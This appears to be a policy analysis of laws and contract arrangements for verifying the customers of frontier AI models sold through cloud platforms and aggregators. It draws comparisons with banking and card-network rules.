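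The Commerce Department's proposed rule covered resellers more fully than any other measure in this section. American resellers of computing power would have needed their own written programmes for identifying customers, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024). Foreign resellers of American providers would have needed them too, so Amazon could not have avoided the checks by selling server time through a partner in Singapore.

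A second part of the proposal would have required reports when foreign customers used American clouds to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. It, too, would not have covered customers who only used someone else's model.

Commerce took comments on the proposed rule until 29 April 2024 but had not issued a final rule by early December 2026. The proposal rested on a 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity and a 2023 order on AI, according to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) reports that the AI order was repealed in January 2025. The repeal removed much of the basis for the training reports but left the 2021 order in place, so Commerce may still have the authority to finalize the customer-check requirement.

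### Export controls and the Remote Access Security Act

Export controls restrict the sale of American goods, software and technology to foreign buyers, but the Commerce Department does not consider cloud services exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced chip may therefore be able to rent one in another country. In April, the House committee on competition with China listed this among the main gaps in American policy in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026).

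The gap appears to extend to finished models. Zhipu, one of the Chinese developers that Anthropic accused of distillation, is on Commerce's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to the organisations it names. If answering Zhipu's prompts from an American server isn't an export, the listing alone doesn't forbid it. Separate rules restrict American support for some foreign weapons and military-intelligence work, but Anthropic's own ownership policy covers Zhipu regardless of the work's purpose.

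The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, would let the Commerce Department treat remote access as it treats exports. The bill covers a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It would not itself require anyone to check a customer, but a company can't apply for a licence to serve a foreign customer without knowing who the customer is.

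Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act mostly talk about chips. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement, gives advanced AI chips as its example of technology that adversaries can reach through the cloud. But the bill would also cover software, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A frontier model is software, so an engineer in Beijing who sends prompts to a GPT model in Singapore could be said to access American software remotely.

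A supplier could reply that this engineer receives only the model's answers, not access to the model. That argument would be weaker for an access tier that lets customers direct a model to attack computer networks, because they then control most of what makes the software dangerous. Commerce would have to decide in its rules whether receiving answers counts as access. It would also have to place a control on the model, since permission to regulate remote access doesn't make every American program a restricted item.

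Under the 2018 export-control law that the bill amends, a company organised under American law is a US person even if foreigners own it, so a Chinese group's subsidiary in Delaware might fall outside the definition of remote access. Anthropic's policy would still bar it as a customer. Checking where the customer is registered would be enough to apply the law in this case, but applying Anthropic's policy would also require checking who owns it.

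The definition refers to access through the internet or a cloud service and doesn't set separate rules for resellers. Commerce would have to decide who needs the licence when, for example, a foreign customer uses OpenRouter credits to reach Claude on Bedrock. If only AWS were responsible, it would have to find out about OpenRouter's customers itself or rely on OpenRouter's checks.

The bill has made little visible progress in the Senate. A similar proposal passed the House in 2024 but died in the Senate, according to Caixin Global. In January, Latham & Watkins (2026) described the new bill as awaiting action in the Senate Banking Committee, and in June FDD Action was still urging Congress to pass it. In September, Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Republicans had agreed to add two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, one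 that would require location tracking on advanced chips and one that concerns machines for making them. No Senate vote on the Remote Access Security Act had surfaced by early December. If the Senate hasn't passed the bill when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

### Other federal proposals

Moolenaar, the chairman who objected to Microsoft's talks with ByteDance, introduced a narrower bill in June with the Democrat Josh Gottheimer. It was another response to Chinese companies renting American chips. The Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies report suspected misuse of their services to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need" to report bad actors. That could help companies worried about breaching customers' confidentiality, but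 the bill wouldn't require any company to look for misuse or find out who its customers are.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced in the House on 15 April, concerns the copying of finished models. The Next Web reported it alongside a memo in which the White House promised to share intelligence about foreign distillation campaigns with American AI companies. The memo sets no rules on which customers those companies may serve.

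O'Brien reports in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution doubted anyone could easily separate unauthorised distillation from the huge volume of legitimate requests. Chan thought it would help if American developers shared information. Platforms would need to take part too, because a developer may have no requests from Bedrock or Azure to compare.

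In their joint September advisory, three American security agencies recommended that developers, cloud platforms and aggregators compare activity. They also advised developers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and to alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. The advisory only recommends these steps, and the three actions it calls immediate do not include verifying who a customer is.

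Two House committees published the *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) on 20 November. It mainly covers how American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, rather than the identity of customers who use American models. The committees obtained information from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor.

The report makes 12 recommendations, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They include an American programme for open-weight models, a list of the AI components in each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. None of the measures Smalley names is a customer check. Two groups of recommendations are closer to the resale problem, and the House Homeland Security Committee's copy of the report gives their headings as sharing threat information and imposing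 costs on illicit extraction. A committee's recommendations don't bind any company unless Congress or an agency acts on them.

The report shows that any law about who may buy a model is limited, because no seller checks the people who download open-weight models. In September an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The committees say that removing the safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. A rule like Commerce's could still reach a foreign customer who rented an American server to run the model, because that customer would be using computing power to run software of its own choice.

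### State laws apply to the company that trained the model

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, defined as those who have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The main duties fall on developers whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish information about each new model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them.

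New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act also covers developers with revenue above $500 million but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 will also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July).

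California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by who trained the model, so a cloud company that only resells a model falls outside the definition, even if it is the seller of record. Neither Amazon nor OpenRouter is the frontier developer of Claude, and Microsoft is not the frontier developer of GPT-6 Astra, even though it sells the model itself. The New York and Illinois laws are also written for large frontier developers, so they probably don't cover a pure reseller either.

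Some platforms are also developers. Google is presumably a large developer under SB 53 because of Gemini, but the law requires each large developer's framework to cover its own frontier models, so Google's duties for Gemini don't extend to the Claude models on its cloud. The law is harder to apply to a platform that gives another company's model a lot of further training. California counts the computing power used for both the original training and later modifications, but it isn't clear whether a company that modifies someone else's model must count the original training too. Microsoft could be the first to test this because it has a broad licence to OpenAI's technology.

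SB 53 doesn't require developers to check customers, but California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to follow its own framework, including any promise to check them. Suppose Anthropic's framework promised that only verified organisations could use Mythos, and a cloud company gave others access by mistake. Anthropic might be liable for breaking its promise, while the cloud company would owe California nothing under SB 53. The law therefore gives developers a reason to demand strict terms from platforms, but also a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

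Incident reporting has a similar gap. If AWS discovered a critical incident in Fable traffic on Bedrock, which Anthropic can't see, SB 53 would not require AWS to tell California or Anthropic. Anthropic would have to report the incident only after discovering it. The gap may rarely matter, because the law defines critical incidents narrowly. They generally involve actual deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, which would probably become public anyway. But a thief who used Claude to break into one company's network could cause considerable damage without meeting that definition.

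In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to collect the identity, payment details and business purpose of any customer buying enough computing to train a very large model. This requirement was much like Egan and Heim's scheme. It would not have applied to customers who only queried a finished model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and its successor, SB 53, has no equivalent provision.

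### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes between a general-purpose AI model, such as Claude, and an AI system, which combines a model with other components such as a user interface. This distinction matters for platforms because the Act defines most of its commercial roles only for systems:

- A *provider* develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.
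- A *downstream provider* builds a system around a model, which may be another company's.
- A *distributor* makes a system available in the EU without being its provider or importer.
- A *deployer* uses a system in its work.

A company that builds a hotel-booking assistant on Claude is a downstream provider, and Anthropic is the provider of the model. A hotel chain that uses the assistant is a deployer. A software shop that resells the assistant is a distributor.

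AWS fits none of these roles neatly when it offers Claude through an API. It didn't develop the model and doesn't sell it under its own name. It isn't clearly a distributor either, since the Act's definition refers to systems and Claude by itself is a model. Bedrock's website arguably turns the model into a system by adding an interface. Counting AWS as a distributor would make little practical difference, because the Act's main duties for distributors concern high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring, and involve checking the product's paperwork. Distributors don't have to verify who buys it. The high-risk duties are not due to start until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

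A platform that changed a model enough could become a provider itself. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when a company modifies a model using more than a third of the computing power it took to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning by a Bedrock customer would take far less.

The AI Act places its strongest model duties on providers of models with systemic risk, which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These providers must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. The duties apply however a customer reaches the finished model, so Anthropic still has them when it sells through Amazon. But the Act largely lets providers choose their measures and doesn't mention customer verification.

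The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, is more specific. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, lists examples of ways to reduce risk, such as releasing a model in stages and at first giving API access only to vetted users. Anthropic's and OpenAI's cybersecurity tiers are measures of this kind. Signatories must choose appropriate safeguards, but they don't have to choose this one. The Code also doesn't specify who should vet users when another company's cloud sells the access.

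Signatories, including Anthropic, must also make it easier for downstream providers, users and other third parties to report serious incidents to them. That could help Anthropic learn about misuse on Bedrock. Amazon has also signed the Code, but as a developer of its own models rather than as the provider of Claude, so the Code doesn't require Amazon to report serious incidents involving Claude to Anthropic.

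The Commission could conceivably ask a developer to vet the customers of one very dangerous model. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer asked to vet customers would have to get the platforms to cooperate through its contracts with them, or stop supplying them.

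| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it binds | Access to a finished model | Resellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sanctions | In force | All US persons and companies | Yes, but no set identity check | Bound like any other US company |
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Proposal from 2023 | Suppliers of very large amounts of computing | Left out | Cloud companies would investigate subletting |
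| Commerce customer-identification rule | Proposed in 2024, never made final | US cloud infrastructure providers | Probably not, except through a general cloud account | US and foreign resellers of computing would run checks |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House only | Depends on Commerce's rules | Possibly, if Commerce controls the model | No separate rule in the definition |
| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in June 2026 | Nobody; reporting is voluntary | Aimed at rented chips | Not specified |
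| California SB 53 | In force | Developers of frontier models | Covers the model, not customer checks | Outside, unless they train a frontier model |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Start on 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Covers the model, not customer checks | Probably outside on the same grounds |
| EU AI Act | Model rules in force | Providers of general-purpose models | Covers the model, no set customer check | Distributor role covers systems, not bare models |

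### The refused firm under these laws

If Anthropic cannot establish who controls a firm and turns it away, the firm can lawfully seek access through AWS instead. AWS must not deal with the firm if its owners are under sanctions, but no law requires AWS to find out who the owners are.

Under Commerce's proposed rule, if the firm were registered in Dubai, AWS would have to identify the owners and might learn what Anthropic had failed to find out. If the firm were registered in Delaware, the checks on foreign customers would probably not apply. Either way, the firm could buy credits from OpenRouter, which would probably have no duty under the rule because it doesn't rent out servers.

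The EU's rules would give Anthropic a reason to worry about the firm only if the firm's access contributed to a systemic risk. None of these laws or proposals would require Anthropic to tell AWS that it had refused the firm, or require AWS to ask.

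## How should responsibility be divided between developer and platform?

No law specifies which company must check a customer who buys a finished model, so developers and platforms have to decide this by contract. The most sensible division is for the platform to check the customer's identity, ownership, location and payment, and for the developer to decide about purpose and access tiers. The developer should remain responsible for its decision to rely on a platform's check. Banks and card companies already use similar rules, with mixed results.

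There are four main ways to divide the work:

- *Developer-only checks*: the developer verifies every customer on every route.
- *Reliance*: the platform verifies the customer, and the developer accepts the result in place of its own check.
- *Split checks*: the platform establishes identity, ownership and payment, and the developer judges purpose and decides who gets an access tier.
- *Joint liability*: both companies answer in full for every customer, whichever of them made the mistake.

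Ordinary sales of Claude on Bedrock resemble reliance, although neither company publishes the conditions. Anthropic's cyber tiers are close to developer-only checks.

### If the developer checks everyone

If only the developer checked customers, the hypothetical firm that Anthropic refused could not go to AWS instead, because the refusal would apply on every cloud, as it already does for the cyber tiers through account linking. The developer also has a strong reason to look for distillation, but a weaker one to prevent other misuse. If a criminal uses Claude to break into a hospital's network, the hospital bears most of the loss, and Anthropic has been paid for the requests.

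But AWS might know more about the refused firm than Anthropic does. A developer that ignored the platform's evidence would sometimes refuse an honest firm, which would then have no other way to buy the model. On Bedrock, the developer would also need AWS to carry out its decisions.

If both the developer and the platform checked customers, honest customers would have to sign up twice. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, warns that customer checks take time and money, can keep some people and businesses from using AI, and can link a verified identity to very personal conversations. It describes such checks mainly for systems with dangerous capabilities, where these drawbacks are easier to justify.

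Approving customers one by one is even slower, and nobody could review millions of ordinary cloud accounts this way. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners and intended to approve each customer itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. The restriction lasted only a few weeks.

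The platforms would also have commercial objections. They would have to tell the developer who their customers were, and the developer could then sell to those customers directly and keep the platform's share of the revenue. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also make their own models, so each would be giving its customer list to a competitor. Some customers would object as well. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* describes large companies that already limit their use of advanced models to protect customers' intellectual property. A company's name reveals much less than its prompts, but such companies may not want a developer to have either one.

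### If the developer relies on the platform

According to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wants the US government to make cloud companies screen customers who develop AI on their infrastructure and report suspicious behaviour. Microsoft has long argued for such screening, and Smith was due to renew the call on 8 December. The proposal wouldn't cover buyers of finished models. It is compatible with Microsoft's sales to ByteDance, because requiring a cloud company to identify a customer doesn't determine whether the company should serve it.

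Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that the case for using cloud companies as gatekeepers carries over from training to finished models, since the same companies often handle both. The practical work differs because customers who train large models are few and easy to identify, while finished models receive huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software. This is a good reason to verify the account once and then monitor its requests, rather than verify each request.

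Relying on the platform to verify customers means that honest customers go through only one check. It also helps confidentiality, because their documents stay with a company that already has them. The platform can act quickly, since it can close the account. The weakness of this arrangement is the platform's incentives, as in the dispute over ByteDance. A platform has more reason to stop stolen accounts and unpaid bills, which cost it money directly, than to stop distillation.

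OpenAI relies on aggregators but has required them to get its approval since 20 November. An app that uses a model only for its own features doesn't need this approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). Approved services must match OpenAI's safeguards, investigate suspected violations and coordinate enforcement, according to Eastmoney's summary of the policy, *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026). Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026) interprets coordinated enforcement to mean that a user banned by one approved service can't move to another. That would partly solve the problem of refused customers going elsewhere, though Eastmoney's shorter summary doesn't go that far.

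These conditions could also reduce competition. Huxiu expects the approval process to protect large, compliant services such as OpenRouter from smaller rivals. It gives the example of b.ai, an aggregator founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun. The service has more than 2 million users, who can log in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously. It would have to change that design considerably to investigate violations, or else stop offering GPT models.

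### If each company does what it does best

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), published by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends "exactly one accountable party per activity". This principle supports splitting the checks between developer and platform. The framework warns that when an incident involves several companies and nobody has been assigned the response, each company blames the others and the response stalls.

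CoSAI doesn't apply its principle to customer checks. It expects platforms to supply tools for managing identities and access and to notify customers of incidents, and it expects model providers to document their models and disclose vulnerabilities. Neither list includes finding out who the customer is, so a developer and a platform could both follow the framework and each leave this task to the other.

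The platform should verify the customer, because it already manages the account. When a model is dangerous enough for the customer's purpose to matter, the developer should judge that purpose, because the developer knows best what the model can do. For ordinary models, a short statement of purpose collected by the platform is enough. The company that runs the servers still has to monitor requests.

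With split checks, AWS could confirm to Anthropic that it knew the refused firm's parent company, and Anthropic could reconsider. Anthropic would learn one fact about one customer without receiving AWS's customer list. Honest customers would repeat little of the checks, and only those who wanted an access tier would need a second approval.

The main danger is that some duties will fall to neither company. If a company in Beijing bought an Irish customer of AWS, AWS might consider its identity check finished, and Anthropic might never learn that the owner had changed. Somebody has to be responsible for keeping customer information up to date as well as for the first check.

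### If both companies are fully liable

Joint liability would protect outsiders best. The hospital in the earlier example could claim its whole loss from either the developer or the platform, without proving which of them failed to check the attacker. Reliance and split checks, by contrast, mostly settle what the two companies owe each other. Both companies earn money from a sale to a criminal who harms someone else, and joint liability would give both a reason to turn down that revenue.

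Making both companies fully responsible would be expensive, however. Each would want to repeat the other's checks and see its files, so customers would face more questions and have less privacy. Each would also have a reason to refuse any customer it had doubts about, because it would earn only a small margin and could lose a great deal. Amazon could pay an occasional large claim, but a small aggregator might not be able to insure against one. CoSAI's objection applies too, since two fully responsible companies can each assume that the other is checking the customer.

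### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose customers can buy a model directly from its developer, through a cloud platform or through an aggregator. The developer's check catches 95% of bad applicants, the platform's catches 90% and the aggregator's catches 40%. The three checks are independent, so failing one doesn't make an applicant more likely to fail another.

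A bad applicant who tries all three routes is stopped at every one with probability 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.342, so the applicant gets in about 66% of the time, even though two of the three checks each stop at least 90% of bad applicants. Raising the aggregator's check to the platform's standard would cut this to about 23%. Requiring a single approval from the developer for every route would cut it to at most 5%.

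The approval has to be a single decision, recorded and applied on every route. If the developer assessed each application without regard to earlier ones, an applicant who tried three times would succeed about 14% of the time. Letting firms reapply, as Anthropic's cyber programme does, is fair to honest firms with new evidence, but reviewers need to see the earlier application.

A shared list of refused applicants would mostly catch people who applied to the strictest company first. If a refusal on one route counted on all of them, a bad applicant would get only one attempt. That attempt would succeed 5% of the time with the developer but 60% of the time with the aggregator, so an applicant who knew this would start with the aggregator.

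Requiring the developer to approve every customer shuts out more honest ones. Suppose each check wrongly refuses 2% of honest customers. With three independent routes, only about 8 in a million are refused everywhere, because honest applicants, like bad ones, can try again elsewhere. If every customer needs the developer's approval, 2% of honest customers are shut out completely. If they must also pass a platform check with the same error rate, the figure rises to 1 − 0.98², or about 4%.

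| Rule | Bad applicants who get in | Honest applicants shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Pass any one of the three checks | 66% | 0.0008% |
| Pass the developer's check | 5% | 2% |
| Pass both the developer's and the platform's checks | 0.5% | 4% |

Whether more checks are worthwhile depends on how many applicants are bad. Suppose 100 bad applicants and 100,000 honest ones apply. Requiring the developer's approval keeps out about 61 more bad applicants and shuts out about 2,000 honest ones, or 33 for each bad one stopped. Adding the platform's check keeps out only four or five more bad applicants and shuts out another 1,960 honest ones, or more than 430 for each bad one stopped. Adding the platform's check might be reasonable for a model that can write working exploits, but it would be hard to justify for one that summarises invoices.

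All of this changes if the checks make the same mistakes. For example, all three companies might accept the same forged registration certificate. In the extreme case, anyone who fools the developer also fools the platform, so requiring both checks lets in 5% of bad applicants instead of 0.5%. If the companies also wrongly refuse the same honest applicants, such as start-ups in countries without an online business register, the second check excludes nobody else. But those start-ups no longer benefit from trying another company, and the same 2% of honest applicants fail on all three routes.

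A second check is useful mainly when it examines different evidence, which is another reason to prefer dividing the checks between developer and platform. An applicant that forges a certificate still has to explain to the developer what its security team does. Even if the explanation is convincing, the applicant's details still have to match the platform's payment records.

### How banks rely on each other

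Banks face a similar problem with correspondent accounts. A bank in Nairobi with no American branch can send its customers' dollar payments through an account at a bank in New York. The New York bank checks the Nairobi bank but usually doesn't check each of the Nairobi bank's customers. A developer is in much the same position when it sees only OpenRouter's account.

International standards are stricter when the Nairobi bank's customers can use the New York account themselves. The New York bank must then satisfy itself that the Nairobi bank has checked those customers and can supply their details on request. Cloud platforms and aggregators resemble this arrangement more closely, because their customers send their own prompts to the developer's model.

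The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, has a separate rule for banks that rely on someone else's customer check. CFATF's *Recommendation 17*, the text posted by FATF's Caribbean counterpart, says that countries may allow this, but "the ultimate responsibility" stays with the relying bank. The bank must immediately obtain the necessary customer information and take steps to make sure it can get copies of the documents. A banking guidance note, Better Regulation's *Using another bank, financial institution or third party* (2020), adds that the company doing the check should itself be supervised for this work.

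Reliance covers the customer's identity, its owners, and the purpose of the relationship. It doesn't cover monitoring after the account opens, which the bank must still do or arrange. On Bedrock, Anthropic could similarly accept AWS's identity check, but it would also have to depend on AWS for monitoring, which banking rules don't let a bank hand over through reliance.

*Part 2 Customer Due Diligence* of Britain's 2007 money-laundering regulations required a firm to get another company's consent before relying on its customer checks. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *FC-1.11 Reliance on Third Parties for Customer Due Diligence* requires an agreement that clearly states what the other company must do. Without consent and a contract, a developer might assume that a platform had checked something it had never agreed to check.

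As Ansari notes, the FATF system has grown over thirty years to cover more than 200 jurisdictions, so customer checks through intermediaries are clearly feasible at a large scale. The checks' effect on crime is much less certain. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized well under 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, though this figure excludes any crimes the checks deterred.

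The Danske Bank case shows how relying on another company to check its customers can fail. Danske's Estonian branch moved about $160 billion through American banks for customers who lived outside Estonia. In 2022 Danske pleaded guilty in the US to misleading those banks about its customers and its controls. The American banks had asked questions, but asking gives little protection if nobody tests the answers. A developer takes the same risk if it relies on a platform's word that it checks its customers.

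The rules have also led banks to refuse whole classes of customer, a practice known as de-risking. A bank may close its accounts in a small country if a fine could exceed everything it earns there. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found that the number of correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments rose. Low profits also contributed to the decline. AI companies could do the same. If a developer faced unlimited liability for customers with hidden Chinese owners, it would be cheaper to refuse every firm with a Chinese director than to investigate each one.

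### How card companies handle small merchants

Card networks faced a similar problem with aggregators when companies such as PayPal began accepting cards on behalf of many small merchants. The networks chose "to regulate rather than prohibit aggregators", according to The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine. In the resulting system, a bank called an acquirer handles card payments for merchants. A payment facilitator signs up small merchants on the acquirer's behalf, much as an aggregator signs up users for a developer's model.

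Visa (2020) sets out who is responsible. The acquirer checks the facilitator, makes sure that the facilitator checks its merchants properly, and remains responsible for the acts of both. Several of Visa's other rules would also suit AI models:

- A facilitator can't sponsor another facilitator, so there is never a long chain of intermediaries between the acquirer and the merchant.
- A merchant must sign directly with the acquirer once its yearly Visa sales exceed $100,000, or $1 million in the US, Canada, Europe and a few other markets.
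- Neither a facilitator nor a merchant can take part if it is on a shared list of merchants whose accounts acquirers have closed.
- Internet pharmacies and telemarketers can't join through a facilitator but may sign up directly with an acquirer.

Visa later relaxed the rule on signing directly. *Visa Card Brand Rules Update to Payment Facilitation*, a consultancy's blog post, says that a larger merchant could stay with its facilitator if the two had worked together under the same acquirer for at least two years. The facilitator also had to report the merchant's sales, disputes and fraud regularly, and the acquirer had to keep overseeing the relationship. A developer could likewise give a platform more freedom as the platform built up a good record.

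According to Visa, the system made it cheaper to serve small merchants and opened card payments to charities, farmers' markets and others that had mostly taken cash. Visa is describing its own product, but the growth of PayPal and similar companies supports the claim. The system has also excluded some businesses. The Green Sheet's list of merchants that facilitators couldn't sign up included credit counsellors and sellers of identity-theft protection, many of them presumably honest. A merchant on Mastercard's version of the shared list normally stays there for five years and can struggle to find a company that will process its payments.

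### Where the comparisons fail

Banks follow these rules because supervisors inspect them and can fine them. A platform that checked Claude customers poorly would generally face only a complaint from Anthropic. Saying that the developer "remains responsible" also means less when no regulator holds it responsible for customer checks.

Card fraud is also easier to detect than AI misuse. Cardholders notice false charges and dispute them, so an acquirer soon learns which facilitators are careless, and it may have to cover the loss if the merchant has disappeared. But if a criminal uses Claude to attack a company's network, the company has no reason to complain to AWS, because it doesn't know that Claude was involved. Distillation may prompt no complaint until a competing model appears.

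Visa's spending threshold would work for only some kinds of misuse. A closer check on large accounts would catch some distillation, but would miss a campaign spread over thousands of small accounts or a criminal attacking a single company. A check meant to catch that kind of criminal has to be triggered by what the model can do, as it is in the cyber tiers.

Anthropic also has less bargaining power than Visa, which writes the rules for its whole network. Anthropic earns too much through Amazon's and Google's clouds to threaten to leave them over weak sign-up checks. And a developer can't take back an answer that a customer has already received, whereas a bank can freeze money that is still in an account.

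### What a contract would need to say

The comparisons suggest four main groups of contract terms, covering minimum checks, notice, audits and liability. Some contracts between developers and the large platforms may already include such terms, but these contracts are mostly confidential.

As a minimum check, the platform would collect a company's legal name, registration number, address and main owners. The Commerce Department's unfinished rule for rented servers is a useful model. It would have required cloud companies to collect names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers and IP addresses, and to identify beneficial owners, according to Lawfare. Resellers could have adopted the original provider's programme for identifying customers, according to the law firm WSGR, so a small aggregator wouldn't have had to design its own.

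The 25% ownership threshold that Egan and Heim suggested could miss a customer in which three Chinese companies each own 20%, for a total of 60%. To apply Anthropic's rule, the platform would also have to ask whether owners from unsupported regions together hold a majority. The contract would need to require a new check when the owners change and a closer one when spending passes a set amount.

For an ordinary customer, the platform could tell the developer that the company had passed verification and report the company's country and controlling owner, without sharing passports or bank details. This is less than banks must share, but it would be enough for most decisions. Banning the developer from using the information for sales would answer the platforms' main commercial objection.

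Each company would also have to notify the other when it suspended a customer for misuse or refused one because of who owned it. A one-day deadline would be reasonable for suspensions, since a thief can do a lot of damage in a week. The notice could contain the customer's company registration number, its account number and a general reason, but none of its prompts. The developer could then require the platform to suspend an account while the two investigated.

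A company that receives a refusal notice should run a new check on the customer rather than refuse automatically. Otherwise an honest firm could end up like a merchant on the card companies' list. The customer should be able to learn the general reason for the notice and send evidence to correct it, unless an investigation requires secrecy. Lawyers would also have to check that the exchange of notices complied with competition law.

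Companies may keep quiet about problems if every report can be used against them. Ansari cites the researcher Chatzipanagiotis, who argues for applying to AI the aviation principle of separating incident reports from decisions about liability. A contract could do this by promising that prompt notice of a problem won't count as an admission of fault. A platform that hid a problem would lose this protection.

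The audit terms should allow someone to test the checks, which nobody did effectively at Danske. The platforms are unlikely to open their customer files to a competitor, so an independent auditor would have to run the tests. The auditor could examine a random sample of accounts and submit test applications with false names or hidden owners. Even 20 test applications would reveal a serious problem, since a platform that catches 90% of bad applicants would stop about 18 of them and one that catches 40% would stop about eight.

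If the platform skips an agreed check, it should compensate the developer for the resulting liability, but not if it did the check properly and was fooled by a good forgery. Without this protection, a cautious platform would refuse whole classes of customer, as some banks have. The developer should answer for its own decisions about access tiers and for ignoring a notice from the platform. The two companies could also agree that either one will handle a claim from an injured third party, and then settle the cost between themselves. This would give the injured party some of the benefit of joint liability without making both companies do every check.

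The contract would also have to state whose sales policy applies when the developer and the platform disagree about whether to sell to a correctly identified customer. OpenAI would need Microsoft's agreement to add such a term to the existing licence between them.
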